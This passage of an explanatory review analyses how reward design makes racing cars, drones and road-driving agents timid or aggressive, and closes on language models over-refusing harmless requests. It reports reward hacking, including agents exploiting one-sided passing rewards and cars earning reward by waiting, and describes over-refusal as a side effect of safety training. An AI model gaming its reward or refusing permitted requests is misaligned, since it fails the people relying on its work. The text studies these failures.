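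The experts were judging driving style, not the quality of the racing. Muslimani and colleagues describe aggressive driving as involving more collisions, more excursions off the track and possibly more attempts to overtake. A reward function that matches the experts' rankings should therefore produce collisions, whether or not they help the car win.

The program could change only two weights, both 0.5 by default. One multiplies the passing reward, and the other multiplies the collision penalty, which depends on the difference in speed. The researchers ran the learning with six random seeds and trained a new agent on each result.

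To match the aggressive rankings, the program raised the passing weight to about 2.7 and cut the collision weight to almost zero. For the timid rankings, it set the passing weight to zero and the collision weight to about 2.4, although one of the six runs reached 4.9.

In the worked example, where a crash happens at a speed difference of 10 m/s and ends the run, the break-even crash probability is 4.8% with the default weights, 11% with the aggressive ones and 2.6% with the timid ones.

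Each agent then drove all 552 cars in the game, starting last behind 19 built-in drivers in a three-lap race. The table gives averages per race. Muslimani and colleagues count an "overtaking attempt" only when the agent moves from behind a nearby car to ahead of it, so failed tries are excluded.

| Reward function | Passing weight | Collision weight | Overtaking attempts | Collisions | Times off track | Finishing place |
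|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 2.7 | near 0 | 4.0 | 24.1 | 7.9 | 17.6 |
| Default, compared with aggressive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 17.0 |
| Default, compared with timid | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 18.0 |
| Timid | 0 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 19.2 |

The aggressive agents had more than twice as many collisions as the default agents and left the track more than twice as often, but they did not pass more cars or finish higher. Muslimani and colleagues suggest that spinning after heavy contact and losing speed on grass and gravel cancelled any advantage.

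The agents may also have had few cars within reach. In separate solo laps, agents trained with a default reward were only about 1% faster than the built-in drivers in the same cars, or roughly eight seconds over three laps. A higher passing reward makes an agent more willing to pass but does not help it catch more cars.

The timid agents made fewer than half as many overtaking attempts as the default agents, had fewer collisions and finished about one place lower. All these differences were statistically significant. The timid agents still passed a car occasionally, as expected given the progress reward.

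The aggressive agents made three times as many overtaking attempts as the timid ones and finished about 1.5 places higher, but had 24 times as many collisions. Part of this gap arises because the researchers selected the most aggressive saved versions of the agents for one side of the comparison and the most timid for the other.

They applied the same rule to the default agents, which is apparently why the default reward has two sets of results. The two sets differ by 1.3 overtaking attempts, almost half the difference between the aggressive and timid agents. A designer can therefore get a noticeably bolder or more cautious driver by picking a different saved version of the agent, without changing the reward function. Selection seems to affect collisions much less.

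The aggressive reward function had an alignment score of 0.77, which means it ordered about 88% of the pairs as the experts did. The timid one scored about −0.27, so it put nearly two-thirds of the pairs in the wrong order. Its score was probably low because the program could not set a weight below zero. The program could stop rewarding passes but could not penalise them, and the progress reward, whose weight was fixed, was still higher for faster drives. The learned weights were perhaps the best available within those limits, and they were still enough to make the agents drive timidly.

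Learning weights worked better when the rankings measured the result itself. In a solo test, Muslimani and colleagues ranked drives by lap time and let the program adjust only the weight of the progress reward. That weight rose from 1 to about 7, which reduced the relative influence of every other term, including the penalties. The new agents averaged 270.7 seconds a lap at Sarthe, compared with 276.0 for the default. In the races, where the rankings were based on aggression, the agents became more aggressive but not more successful.

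### One policy with an adjustable style

Learned weights still produce one fixed driving style per training run. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues, 2026) describes a single policy that can drive in many styles. The reward function has a fixed part for the task and a part that depends on a list of style settings. At the start of each training race, the system draws new settings at random, uses them to calculate the reward, and gives them to the policy and the critic as extra inputs. The policy is therefore trained under many reward functions and learns which driving suits each one. Muslimani and colleagues used an agent of this kind to record the races that their experts ranked.

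One version for Gran Turismo has separate weights for overtaking and defending, each between 0 and 2, along with weights for saving tyres and fuel. Capobianco and colleagues measured the effect of the tyre and fuel weights, but they report no results for overtaking and defending. The strongest tyre and fuel settings let the car run up to 60% longer before a pit stop but made each lap two to three seconds slower.

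Separate weights could also recreate the one-sided passing reward. If the overtaking weight multiplies ground gained and the defending weight multiplies ground lost, as their names suggest, then a user who sets overtaking to 2 and defending to 0 lets the agent collect reward by repeatedly losing ground and regaining it.

Aggressiveness has a different control, which Capobianco and colleagues tested in a separate agent. Instead of changing the reward for passing, the user sets how much room the agent should leave around other cars. One threshold, ξ_lon, is a distance along the car's length of between 0 and 2 metres. The other, ξ_lat, is a sideways distance of between 0 and 1 metre. At each step, the agent receives this (negative) reward, summed over nearby opponents:

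min(0, d_lon − ξ_lon) + min(0, d_lat − ξ_lat)

Here d_lon and d_lat are the gaps between the bodies of the two cars. Suppose the thresholds are 1 metre lengthwise and 0.75 metres sideways, and a rival is level with the agent and half a metre to its side. The lengthwise gap is zero, which is 1 metre below its threshold, and the sideways gap is 0.25 metres below its threshold, so the agent loses 1.25 at that step. It would lose nothing if both thresholds were zero.

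This penalty applies at every step that the agent is too close to another car, whereas a collision penalty applies only if the cars touch. As written, the lengthwise part applies whenever a nearby car is level with the agent, even if there is plenty of room between them. The agent is therefore always penalized for driving alongside a rival, and the total penalty rises with the lengthwise threshold.

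Each test race at Sarthe lasted four laps and had five cars of the same model. Two agents used the setting under test and started either at the back or at the front. The other three drove with sideways thresholds of 0.5 or 0.75 metres. Capobianco and colleagues averaged the results over 50 cars of the game's GT3 class.

When the two agents started at the back, a smaller sideways threshold helped them gain more places and win more often, but they also had more collisions. When they started at the front, the smaller threshold helped them hold their positions by blocking, again with more collisions. With larger thresholds, the agents kept their distance and backed away when another car approached. They overtook less, won less and collided less.

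Bolder driving helped the agent in these races, although Muslimani and colleagues' aggressive agents had gained nothing from it. A smaller threshold lets the agent drive closer to other cars but leaves the ordinary collision penalties in place, whereas Muslimani and colleagues' aggressive reward had almost removed the penalty for contact.

The opponents may matter just as much. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75 metres, the other three cars had their own incentive to make room, so an agent that left less space could take advantage of them. The results do not show how it would perform against rivals that do not yield, or what would happen if every car used the boldest setting.

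Capobianco and colleagues did not measure the effect of changing the aggressiveness setting in the middle of a race, but they did measure switching in another game, Horizon Forbidden West, where an agent fights machines with a choice of weapons. When asked to use a different weapon, the agent took 3.5 steps on average to select it, less than a second, and still won nearly all its fights. The racing agent receives its settings in the same way, so it could probably switch too, although becoming cautious halfway through a pass is riskier than changing weapons.

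### What the setting leaves to its user

With an adjustable policy, a designer does not have to retrain the agent for each preference. The designer can also test a series of settings and see how many extra collisions come with each place gained, which is hard when every setting needs its own training run. Training one network for many styles does not necessarily make it worse at each of them. Capobianco and colleagues trained specialist agents for five styles in Horizon Forbidden West, and in two of those styles the specialists won far fewer fights than the adjustable agent.

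The settings are reliable only within the range covered in training, and each part of that range needs its own tests because an average can hide differences between settings. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025) give a simulated road car adjustable weights for aggressiveness, comfort, speed and efficiency, on top of a fixed reward for driving safely. More weight on aggressiveness produced significantly harder acceleration. However, the reported collision rates are averages over 540 combinations of weights, so they do not show whether the aggressive settings were more dangerous. The fixed safety reward does not rule this out, because a large enough style reward can outweigh it.

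Names can also mislead users. In Surmann and colleagues' system, aggressiveness means accelerating and turning hard, and its formula does not include other cars. In Capobianco and colleagues' agent, it means leaving less room. Users can at least picture a distance in metres, but few people could predict how a car with a passing weight of 2.7 will drive.

Another kind of control changes how much weight the agent gives to its worst outcomes, for example through the level of CVaR. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, point out that a fixed level adapts poorly as the danger changes along a route. A rule that adjusts the level automatically, for example by making the agent more cautious near obstacles, works only if the sensors detect the danger. Their method considers many ways of weighting good and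 bad outcomes and takes the action that does best under the least favourable one, so the designer doesn't have to choose a level.

In simulated navigation, this reduced collisions and helped vehicles reach their goals more often. For a racing car, it could easily bring back timid driving, as CVaR did in the worked example.

Capobianco and colleagues write that balancing task performance against style is ultimately up to the user. But in a race against other people, a user who chooses a small threshold gains places, while the drivers around that car also suffer the collisions without having chosen the setting. Organisers could limit the range of thresholds, but they would first have to decide how much contact is acceptable, as the stewards did when they judged GT Sophy.

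## Controlled comparisons: overtaking without a reward for gaining ground

Muslimani and colleagues' timid agents still passed a car occasionally when the passing reward was set to zero. In two other studies, one with small cars and one with drones, agents overtook regularly without any reward for gaining ground. Results in both studies were worse with a reward for overtaking.

### Small cars among slower rivals

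In *Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Steiner and colleagues trained cars for F1TENTH, a racing competition for one-tenth-scale autonomous cars. The agent receives its speed, its steering angle and ten laser-measured distances to its surroundings, but no data on a rival's position or speed.

Early versions of the reward included a bonus for overtaking. The cars then drove badly whenever no opponent was directly in front of them, so Steiner and colleagues removed the bonus, which they thought encouraged reward hacking. They give neither its formula nor any measurements. The bonus may have been too large, or one-sided and open to reward loops.

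The final reward at each step is

R = R_P (1 − 0.7P_O − 0.3P_S) − P_C

R_P is the progress along the track since the last step. P_O rises from 0 to 1 as the nearest wall or car comes within about half a metre, and P_S is a similar measure of abrupt steering. P_C is the penalty of 25 for a collision, which ends the run. A car that drives smoothly but very close to a rival therefore keeps only 30% of its progress reward. A tight pass reduces the reward while it lasts, but the car can then drive faster for as long as it stays in front.

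The agent trained on 24 simulated tracks, starting each run behind four cars controlled by Follow the Gap, a simple program that steers towards the widest opening. Their top speed was 1.5 m/s and the agent's was 2 m/s. With no crash penalty, an agent held to three-quarters of its free speed should accept a crash risk of up to 25%, compared with 3.8% in the worked example. The penalty of 25 lowers the acceptable risk, but the agent still had far more to gain from passing than a racing car usually does.

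Steiner and colleagues compared this agent with one that had trained alone. Each made 300 attempts to pass a single slower car on a new simulated track. The agent trained among rivals succeeded in 88% of attempts and the agent trained alone in 55%. Every failed attempt ended in a crash, never in the agent running out of time behind its rival. The failures of the agent trained alone therefore reflected a lack of skill around other cars more than excessive caution.

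The results on real cars were almost the same, at 87% and 56%. Steiner and colleagues had to reduce the agent's top speed to 1.5 m/s because of delays in the steering, and they limited the rival to half that speed, 0.75 m/s.

This is good evidence that practice among other cars teaches an agent to pass them, but weak evidence against a passing reward, because the comparison included no agent with the early bonus. The practice also made the agent's solo lap times less consistent than those of the agent trained alone. Both agents were slower on average than Follow the Gap. Steiner and colleagues acknowledge that chances to overtake would be rare without the speed advantage, and their reward gives the agent no reason to pass an equally fast rival.

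### Drones rewarded for leading

Racing against rivals with identical machines is a harder test. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025) compares four ways of training 32-gram drones to race through a series of gates.

| Training | Rival present | Main reward |
|---|---|---|
| Solo, progress | No | Metres gained towards the next gate |
| Solo, gates | No | Passing gates and completing laps |
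| Progress plus overtaking | Yes | Metres gained towards the next gate and on the rival |
| Competitive | Yes | Passing gates and completing laps, with more for leading |

Under the competitive reward, a drone earns 10 for passing a gate while leading, 5 for passing one while behind, and 50 for finishing a lap first. It also loses a little for abrupt commands and for crashing. The overtaking term in the third row resembles Gran Turismo's and applies when the rival is at most 5 metres behind or 10 metres ahead.

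The drones raced on a figure-of-eight track and a more complex one, each with and without obstacles. Every pair of policies competed in 50 simulated three-lap races on each layout, and the competitive policy won 91.17% of its races on average. Without obstacles, it beat the solo progress policy in all 50 races on the figure-of-eight track and in 42 of 50 on the complex track.

Some contests were closer than the average suggests: on the open figure of eight, the competitive policy won only 62% of its races against the solo gate policy and 66% against the policy with the overtaking term. Pasumarti and colleagues attribute many of the races it failed to win to the other drone flying into theirs or behaving erratically. The policy trained with the overtaking term added to the progress reward often lost more races than the one trained alone on progress.

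The obstacle tracks raised the average because the policies trained on progress could not get round them. In a separate test, the two solo policies each attempted 50 three-lap runs on every layout. The table gives the share of runs each policy completed and the average lap time where available.

| Layout | Solo, progress | Solo, gates |
|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight | 100% (4.76 s) | 100% (5.29 s) |
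| Figure of eight with obstacles | 0% | 98% (5.72 s) |
| Complex track | 98% (5.68 s) | 94% (6.42 s) |
| Complex track with obstacles | 0% | 0% (10.08 s) |

The obstacles forced a drone to move away from the next gate before it could reach it, and the progress reward is negative whenever the distance to the gate grows. Pasumarti and colleagues conclude that this reward stopped the drones from finding a way round. But a drone that backs off by a metre recovers the lost reward when it returns, so the detour loses almost no reward apart from the effect of discounting. Giving up the rest of the race loses much more. The best policy under the progress reward would probably still go round the obstacle, but the drone has difficulty discovering it because the penalty comes at once and the drone has never reached the later gain.

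On the complex track with obstacles, the solo progress policy did not complete a lap or hit any gates or obstacles. The drone may have learned to stop short, much like the cars that stood still under a heavy wall penalty, but it could also have fallen or left the course.

The real-world trials had only three races for each pair of policies. On the figure of eight, the competitive policy outperformed the solo progress policy head to head, but the two had the same average win rate over all opponents. The competitive policy drew all three races against the policy with the overtaking term, which lost consistently to every other policy. The policy with the overtaking term flew so strangely on real hardware that the competitive drone crashed twice while clearly ahead and once in the rush to the first gate. On the complex track, the competitive policy won two races against the solo progress policy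 and drew the third.

### How much shaping remains

Pasumarti and colleagues describe their agents as rewarded "only for finishing a lap before their opponent" and conclude that such sparse rewards are sufficient. Their formula is less sparse than that, because it also rewards gate passes. A lap of either track includes six, so a drone receives a reward roughly once a second even if it never leads. Like the car's progress reward, these rewards encourage the drone to move around the track, but they come in larger and less frequent steps. The solo gate policy learned to fly the open tracks from them without a rival.

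Rewarding only wins might not have given a drone enough to learn from, just as a fixed penalty per step was not enough for GT Sophy. Pasumarti and colleagues did not train a drone without the gate rewards, so their experiment supports only the narrower claim that a drone can learn to race without feedback at every step or a reward for metres gained on its rival.

The formula also rewards leading more than following. A drone that leads for a whole lap earns 110, and one that follows earns 30. Ignoring discounting and the crash penalty of 2, a following drone should try to overtake at any crash risk below about 73%, assuming that it would keep the lead if it succeeded and that a crash would end all further reward. The competitive reward therefore gives the drone a very strong reason to get in front. The drone can't profit from repeatedly dropping back and overtaking again, because it gives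 up the higher reward at each gate it passes while behind.

It also gives the drone a reason to make its rival crash, since the lead is then safe. In one real race, a drone with a narrow lead flew wide on its way into a gate and forced the drone behind it into the frame. Pasumarti and colleagues present this as a blocking tactic that nobody had programmed. Gran Turismo's stewards might have judged it a foul, but the drone reward has no equivalent of GT Sophy's penalties for unsporting contact.

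The competitive drone slowed down after its rival crashed. Its average speed on the complex track fell from 5.9 to 5.3 m/s, and its speed at the final gate fell from 8.3 to 5.4 m/s. This caution is sensible because, with no rival left, the drone earns the full reward for every gate and lap as long as it stays in the air. Flying faster only brings those rewards slightly sooner, while a crash loses all that remain.

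Slowing down makes the agent more likely to finish a race it is already winning, so the policy is not timid. An agent that maximises its average return would do the same, although Pasumarti and colleagues call the behaviour risk-averse. A designer who also wanted fast laps would have to reward them separately.

### Explaining the contrast with Gran Turismo

In Gran Turismo, Wurman and colleagues' agents lost nearly five points a race without the passing reward. Differences in speed explain most of the contrast with the small cars. Steiner and colleagues' car could go a third faster than its rivals in training, so the reward for progress alone made passing worthwhile. The opponents in the Gran Turismo ablation were about as fast as the agent. The drones were also evenly matched, and the reward that worked best for them included a bonus for leading. These results are consistent if an agent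 needs some reward for being in front only when its rival is about as fast.

They do not explain why the drones' overtaking term failed, even though it rewards a drone for getting ahead. Its range may have contributed to the failure. Judging by the solo progress policy's times and speeds, a lap was about 19 metres on the figure of eight and 28 metres on the complex track. The term covered 15 metres, more than half a lap on either track. In Gran Turismo, the passing reward covers 60 metres of a circuit several kilometres long.

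The drones' reward term was probably active most of the time, so it acted much like a second progress reward. It would have strengthened the incentive that already kept the drones from going round obstacles, and the rival's movements would have added fluctuations in the reward that the drones could not control.

Pasumarti and colleagues suggest a different reason: two dense terms (rewards given at every step) are hard to balance, which may have led training to a poor solution. They did not test this by varying the weights. In Gran Turismo, agents have raced well with a passing weight of either 0.5 or 3, so the weights there do not need especially careful balancing.

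Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also got good results from several dense terms, in races with up to four real drones. Their reward combines progress towards the next gate, a penalty for flying very close to another drone and a small reward for race position. In a race of four, the leader earns 0.01 per step for its position and the last drone earns 0.0025. At the drones' average speed of about 15 m/s, progress earns 0.3 per step, so the difference between first and last place is only 2.5% of that.

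In simulation, their policy completed about 90% of the race distance on average when four copies raced each other. In real races, it finished ahead of a five-time Swiss champion nearly every time. So dense rewards alone do not prevent good racing. But this track had no obstacles, and Geles and colleagues saw few overtakes because all the drones flew close to the fastest possible line.

Gran Turismo's progress reward follows the road, so it never penalises a car for going round a bend. A reward based on straight-line distance to a gate works on an open course but fails when an obstacle blocks the way. This difference explains the failures with obstacles, but not the solo progress policy's 50 consecutive defeats on the open figure of eight.

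The number of rivals probably matters too. In a duel, a drone that gets in front early may never need to pass anyone, and speed decides most of the race. With more rivals, speed alone is a poor strategy. When Geles and colleagues raced four copies of a policy trained alone, the chance of a collision at the first gate was 85%. In mixed races of four, policies of this kind still took first place more often than any other kind, but most of them failed to finish. A passing reward like Gran Turismo's also has more effect when there are many rivals. Pasumarti and colleagues raced only two drones at a time, so their reward for leading has not been tested in larger races.

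The choice of training opponents has the most evidence behind it. Pasumarti's *Learning to Overtake in Drone Racing via Recurrent Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier student-style project, trained a drone against a single rival, a fixed policy that could already fly fast. One version "refuses to fly past" its rival despite clear opportunities, even though it was rewarded at every step for being ahead. Pasumarti suggests this drone had spent nearly all its training behind the stronger rival and never discovered overtaking. It also lost control when the rival pulled away, so it may have learned to fly only by following. A reward for being ahead at each gate did not help either. Only networks with a memory of recent events learned to overtake, and the best of them kept the lead after four of eight passes.

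The later drones had no such memory, yet they overtook and blocked each other. They had learned together from the start, so neither faced an expert while it was still a beginner. The simulator, the networks and the rewards had changed too, but the result fits Pasumarti's suggestion that a weaker rival gives a learner the chance to discover the value of being in front.

Policies that learn together can do poorly against opponents they did not train with. Geles and colleagues found that drones from the same training run avoided each other almost perfectly, but completed only about 60% of the race distance when each policy flew against copies of itself. The competitive drone's crashes against an erratic opponent look like the same problem.

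To solve this, Geles and colleagues trained their policy against a varied league. Three-quarters of the opponents were earlier versions of the agent, and the rest came from a fixed pool that included some drones that did not react to others. Averaged over fields of one to eight drones, this policy crashed in 23.30% of cases, compared with 77.99% for policies trained alone, and was only 0.03 seconds a lap slower. Training with a few reckless opponents did not make it timid, whereas GT Sophy's developers found that agents trained only against aggressive cars became avoidant.

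### A reward for being in front

Rewarding a car for being ahead is an older idea. *Competitive Policy Optimization* (2020) describes a simulated race between two miniature cars in which one car's reward for being ahead is the other's loss. The cars learned to overtake. *Autonomous overtaking trajectory optimization using reinforcement learning and opponent pose estimation* (Cihlar, Šiktar and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar reward for an F1TENTH car. The car receives 1 at each step when it is in front and −1 when it is behind. When it is within three waypoints of its rival, the reward changes gradually from one value to the other, so the car has an incentive to draw alongside as well as to finish the pass.

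On a real car, the policy overtook a slower robot without a collision in "multiple runs", but Cihlar and colleagues do not give a success rate. The car weaved from side to side, and the policy failed on a looped track smaller than the one it had trained on. The reward for being in front was one of seven terms, and they did not train a policy without it, so the demonstration shows that a working system can include such a reward but not how much the reward contributed.

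### Leaving safety to a separate controller

A designer can also have a separate program handle collision avoidance instead of the learned policy. In *Safe Overtaking for Autonomous Racing Using Hierarchical Optimization and Learning-Based Control* (Jardali, Yin and Liu, 2026), one program chooses which side to pass on, and another steers, brakes and keeps the car outside a safety zone around each rival. The learned policy only sets how quickly the car may use up its safety margin. A setting near 0 makes the car approach other cars slowly, and a setting of 1 lets it go straight to the edge of the zone. Training rewards each overtake and penalises collisions and leaving the track.

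Jardali and colleagues tested the system in 100 simulated runs over four tracks, with rivals driving at 10% to 80% of full pace. The learned policy completed 200 seconds without colliding or leaving the track in 67% of runs. The best fixed settings did so in 58% on the same tracks, a difference that could be due to chance. In a smaller test on Laguna Seca, the track used for training, a fixed setting of 0.5 succeeded in 60% of runs and the learned policy in 50%, although the fixed setting had done much worse there in the main test.

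The extreme settings are more informative. The car survived 11% of the runs at the boldest setting, 0.95, and only 10% at the most cautious, 0.05, where it made fewer than half as many overtakes as it did under the learned policy. Keeping a larger margin did not make the car safer. The hardware test used a fixed setting and a virtual opponent, so it does not show that the learned policy works on a real car.

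A safety filter, which overrides a driving program's commands when necessary, can cause timid driving by itself if its only goal is to avoid a crash. In *Winning a Won Game*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested the same driving program with three safety filters, running 1,000 simulated F1TENTH races with each. An overtake counted only if the car then held the lead for five seconds.

| Goal of the safety filter | Races without a collision | Overtakes per race | Time for two laps |
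|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid crashes | 98.2% | 1.00 | 111.4 s |
| Avoid crashes and get ahead | 56.8% | 3.59 | 116.4 s |
| Avoid crashes, get ahead and stay there safely | 98.0% | 9.63 | 97.4 s |

The filter that only avoided crashes left the car stuck behind a slower rival. Adding the goal of getting ahead produced more passes but many more collisions, because the car could take the lead where it could not safely stay ahead. Oh and colleagues fixed this by counting a pass as reachable only if the car could also hold the lead without crashing. The car then overtook almost ten times as often as with the first filter, at practically the same level of safety.

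## Evidence from outside racing: road driving and language models

Staying behind a slower car gives up places in a race, but on the road it usually just means arriving a little later. Overtaking on the road also puts some of the danger on pedestrians and other drivers who never agreed to the risk. Sometimes a road car is right to wait, for example at a red light or at a junction with no gap in the traffic.

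A designer therefore cannot fix a hesitant road car by rewarding it for getting ahead. The reward has to distinguish needless waiting from necessary waiting, and a simple penalty for lost time does not. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) describes a car whose path is blocked by a stationary obstacle. A human would wait for as long as the obstacle stayed there, but an agent that loses reward for every step without progress may earn a higher total reward by driving into it. Suppose the penalty for each step of waiting is 0.1 and γ is 0.99. The discounted penalties for waiting forever then add up to 10, so if a crash ends the run, any collision penalty below 10 makes crashing the better choice.

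For this reason, Abouelazm and colleagues do not penalise a car that runs out of time. They still give progress a substantial weight, because a car rewarded too little for progress may learn never to move. Their main change is a penalty that grows as the car gets dangerously close to others for the speeds involved. At simulated junctions without traffic lights, the penalty reduced collisions by 21% on average compared with earlier reward functions, and the cars got further along their routes.

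### How many crashes a reward function accepts

Knox and colleagues worked out how safely a car must drive before a given reward function scores driving above staying parked. They compare three trips: one that reaches its destination, one that crashes halfway, and one in which the car never leaves its parking space. They convert p, the chance of success at which driving and parking break even, into a distance:

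km per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the trip

The fraction is the number of successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 adds the half trip before the crash. Suppose a 1 km trip earns 10 for progress and a crash has a penalty of 95. A trip that crashes halfway earns 5 − 95 = −90, so p is 0.9 and the result is 9.5 km. Under this reward function, a car that crashes once every 10 km should drive, but one that crashes once every 9 km should stay parked.

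For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the distance between police-reported collisions for American drivers. Drivers aged 50 to 60 go the furthest between collisions, and those aged 16 and 17 the least far. As a third benchmark, they put the risk for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old at 37 times that for a sober one. The law lets sober teenagers drive but forbids drunk driving, so these figures roughly indicate the risk that American society accepts.

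Nine published reward functions gave enough information for the test. Under seven of them, a car certain to crash halfway through its trip would score higher by setting off than by staying parked. The other two ranked parking above a certain crash, but even the stricter of them would score driving above parking for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because one of the nine came from a racing game and police reports miss many minor collisions, but neither problem comes close to explaining a factor of 2,000.

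Given these numbers, curing caution with more reward for speed or progress is risky. In the example, the distance is the collision penalty divided by the progress reward per kilometre, 95 / 10. Doubling the progress reward to get a hesitant car moving halves the distance to 4.75 km. Requiring 100,000 km per crash would take a penalty of a million, which would keep almost any agent parked early in training unless the designer raised the penalty gradually.

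*BXRL* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in a training run on a simulated motorway. The agent first learned to avoid crashes by slowing down and keeping to the right-hand lane, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.85. It then learned to speed up and had more collisions, because the extra reward for speed outweighed the penalty for collisions. A designer who treated the slow phase as a fault and raised the speed reward would probably have made the later collisions worse.

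### Waiting through a green light

A road car can also learn to wait because it receives reward for waiting. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) examines Roach, a well-known reinforcement-learning driver for the CARLA driving simulator. Roach's reward function adds up terms for the right speed, position and orientation. At a red light the right speed is zero, so a stationary car receives the full speed reward. CARLA's lights stay red for a long time and green only briefly, and the car sometimes learned to sit through the green and wait for the next red. In many training runs it eventually stopped doing this, but the trained drivers still slowed down as they approached green lights.

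Lowering the collision penalty would not have helped, since this car was not avoiding a collision. Jaeger and colleagues replaced the sum of terms with a reward for the percentage of the route completed at each step. A whole route is worth 100, however long it takes. Minor violations such as speeding reduce the reward for that step, while colliding or running a red light ends the drive with a penalty of 1. The car now gets no reward for waiting at a green light, and waiting at a red one reduces its return only because later rewards are discounted.

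With the usual amount of experience in each training update, the new reward reached a driving score of 21, against 34 for Roach's reward. (The score is the share of the route completed, reduced for each infraction.) With four times as much experience per update, the new reward reached 38 and Roach's fell to 2. On many routes, the car trained with Roach's reward did not drive, because standing still kept its position and orientation rewards high.

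Jaeger and colleagues then trained their driver on 300 million steps of experience, 30 times as many as Roach. It scored 64, compared with 22 for Roach as originally trained. It completed 82% of the route on average instead of 77%, its rate of collisions with other vehicles was 85% lower, and its rate of infractions for driving too slowly was 76% lower. The reward by itself explains only part of the improvement, since a version trained on 10 million steps scored 31, and it helped mainly by making the larger training run possible.

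This reward function would fail Knox and colleagues' first test, because a car that crashes halfway earns 49 and a parked car earns 0. On a 2 km route, a car that crashes after 20 metres already earns as much as a parked one. Jaeger and colleagues keep the penalty small on purpose, so that an agent early in training does not lose reward by starting to drive. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) similarly explains that cars are removed after a collision without any penalty so that the learned estimates of future reward cannot become too pessimistic.

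The trained car still has a strong reason to avoid crashing, because a crash makes it lose the rest of the route. So a reward function can fail the test and still produce a fairly careful driver. But such a function can't show when a driver is too dangerous to be on the road.

### Progress first, then safety

Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk*, started with a planner that had learned from recorded human driving and made rather little progress. In the first of two training stages, the reward was the overall score of NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recorded traffic. Progress is the easiest part of that score to improve. In the second stage, any path that hit something or left the road earned nothing from the planning reward. Other paths earned points for safety and for ending near the place the human driver had reached.

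The table compares this order with the alternatives. All scores are out of 100, and a higher collision score means fewer collisions.

| Training | Collision score | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting planner | | 81.7 | 87.8 |
| Progress stage only | 94.8 | 88.8 | 85.7 |
| Safety stage only | 99.1 | 81.5 | 89.7 |
| Both aims together | 98.0 | 85.4 | 85.9 |
| Safety, then progress | 98.9 | 83.7 | 90.2 |
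| Progress, then safety | 98.6 | 88.9 | 91.8 |
| Human drivers | 100.0 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

The progress stage removed the excess caution but made the planner worse overall. The safety stage then recovered most of the lost performance while keeping the progress. The final planner still scored slightly worse on collisions than the one trained on safety first, and it made more progress than the human drivers, who had no collisions. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a collision matters, which is set in the overall score by the choice of weights.

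Song and colleagues also left the stronger collision penalties until last but, unlike Ye and colleagues, did not test the reverse order. Ye and colleagues' comparison does not isolate the effect of order, because the safety-first recipe also took ten rounds of training instead of five and ended with a different reward.

The reward for ending near the human's position handles necessary waiting well, because if the human driver waited, a planner that waits will usually end up in about the right place. However, this reward requires recordings of good driving. The other road users in NAVSIM also do not react to the planner's choices, so the benchmark can't show whether a bolder planner forces other drivers to brake.

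*CARE-Drive* (2026) rewarded progress more directly, with a bonus conditional on safety. The bonus raised the overall score by only 0.10, from 88.74 to 88.84. Doubling its weight brought the score slightly below the original 88.74.

### Merging and stand-offs

Merging into dense traffic is probably the closest thing on the road to overtaking an equally fast rival, because the gap may never open unless the car moves towards it. *CARGO* (2026) trains cooperating cars with a method that attributes responsibility for dangerous situations. In dense traffic, its cars merged successfully in 31.00% of runs, compared with 18.67% for the most successful competing method. Their crash rate was 56% lower than that of the safest competing method, and they merged faster than cars trained by any other method, so reducing crashes did not require more hesitation.

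More than two-thirds of these runs still failed, and in many of the failures the car neither crashed nor merged. A car that never left the slip road would get a perfect score if it were judged only on crash rate.

Some designers penalise waiting only where it serves no purpose. *Z-Merge* (2025) has a "deadlock penalty" that grows as a merging car nears the end of the acceleration lane, to keep cars from getting stuck there. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), the car earns a moderate reward for a correct stop, such as at a pedestrian crossing, and loses the same amount for an unnecessary one. Another version of that reward made the car stop too early. When the developers relaxed its thresholds, the car avoided the penalty altogether and learned to break the rules.

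Agents sometimes wait for reasons other than their reward. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained drivers on a map of the Estonian city of Tartu, in traffic made up of copies of the same policy. In CARLA, the drivers got stuck in 17% of test scenarios. Sometimes the car pulled out to pass, met an oncoming vehicle, and both stopped for good. Sometimes it stopped in the middle of a tight turn although it had room to finish, which Sisask and colleagues attributed to a lack of such turns in training. The reward already encouraged moving and reaching each waypoint, so this looks more like GT Sophy's hesitation in July 2021 than like hesitation caused by a badly weighted penalty.

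The same drivers often ran stop signs, because the reward included nothing for stopping there. Sisask and colleagues watched 117 of these violations. In 62% there was nobody to give way to, but in 14% the car created a dangerous situation by not stopping. A driver can evidently be too timid in a tight turn and too bold at a junction, so adjusting a single setting for boldness would correct one fault and worsen the other.

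### Language models that refuse harmless requests

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, the programs behind chatbots. The action is an answer to a user's request, and the reward usually comes from another model that grades the answer. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) use the term "over-refusal" for a common side effect of safety training, in which the model gives fewer harmful answers but also refuses more harmless requests.

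The arithmetic is the same as for the racing car. Suppose a refusal earns 0, a useful answer earns h, and an answer that the grader judges harmful costs C. If the chance of a harmful verdict is q, answering earns more on average only when

q < h / (h + C)

With h = 1 and C = 9, the model should refuse any request with more than a 10% chance of a harmful verdict. If the reward penalises harmful answers but doesn't reward helpful ones, h is zero and the model should refuse any request that carries a risk, which might include a question about killing a frozen computer program.

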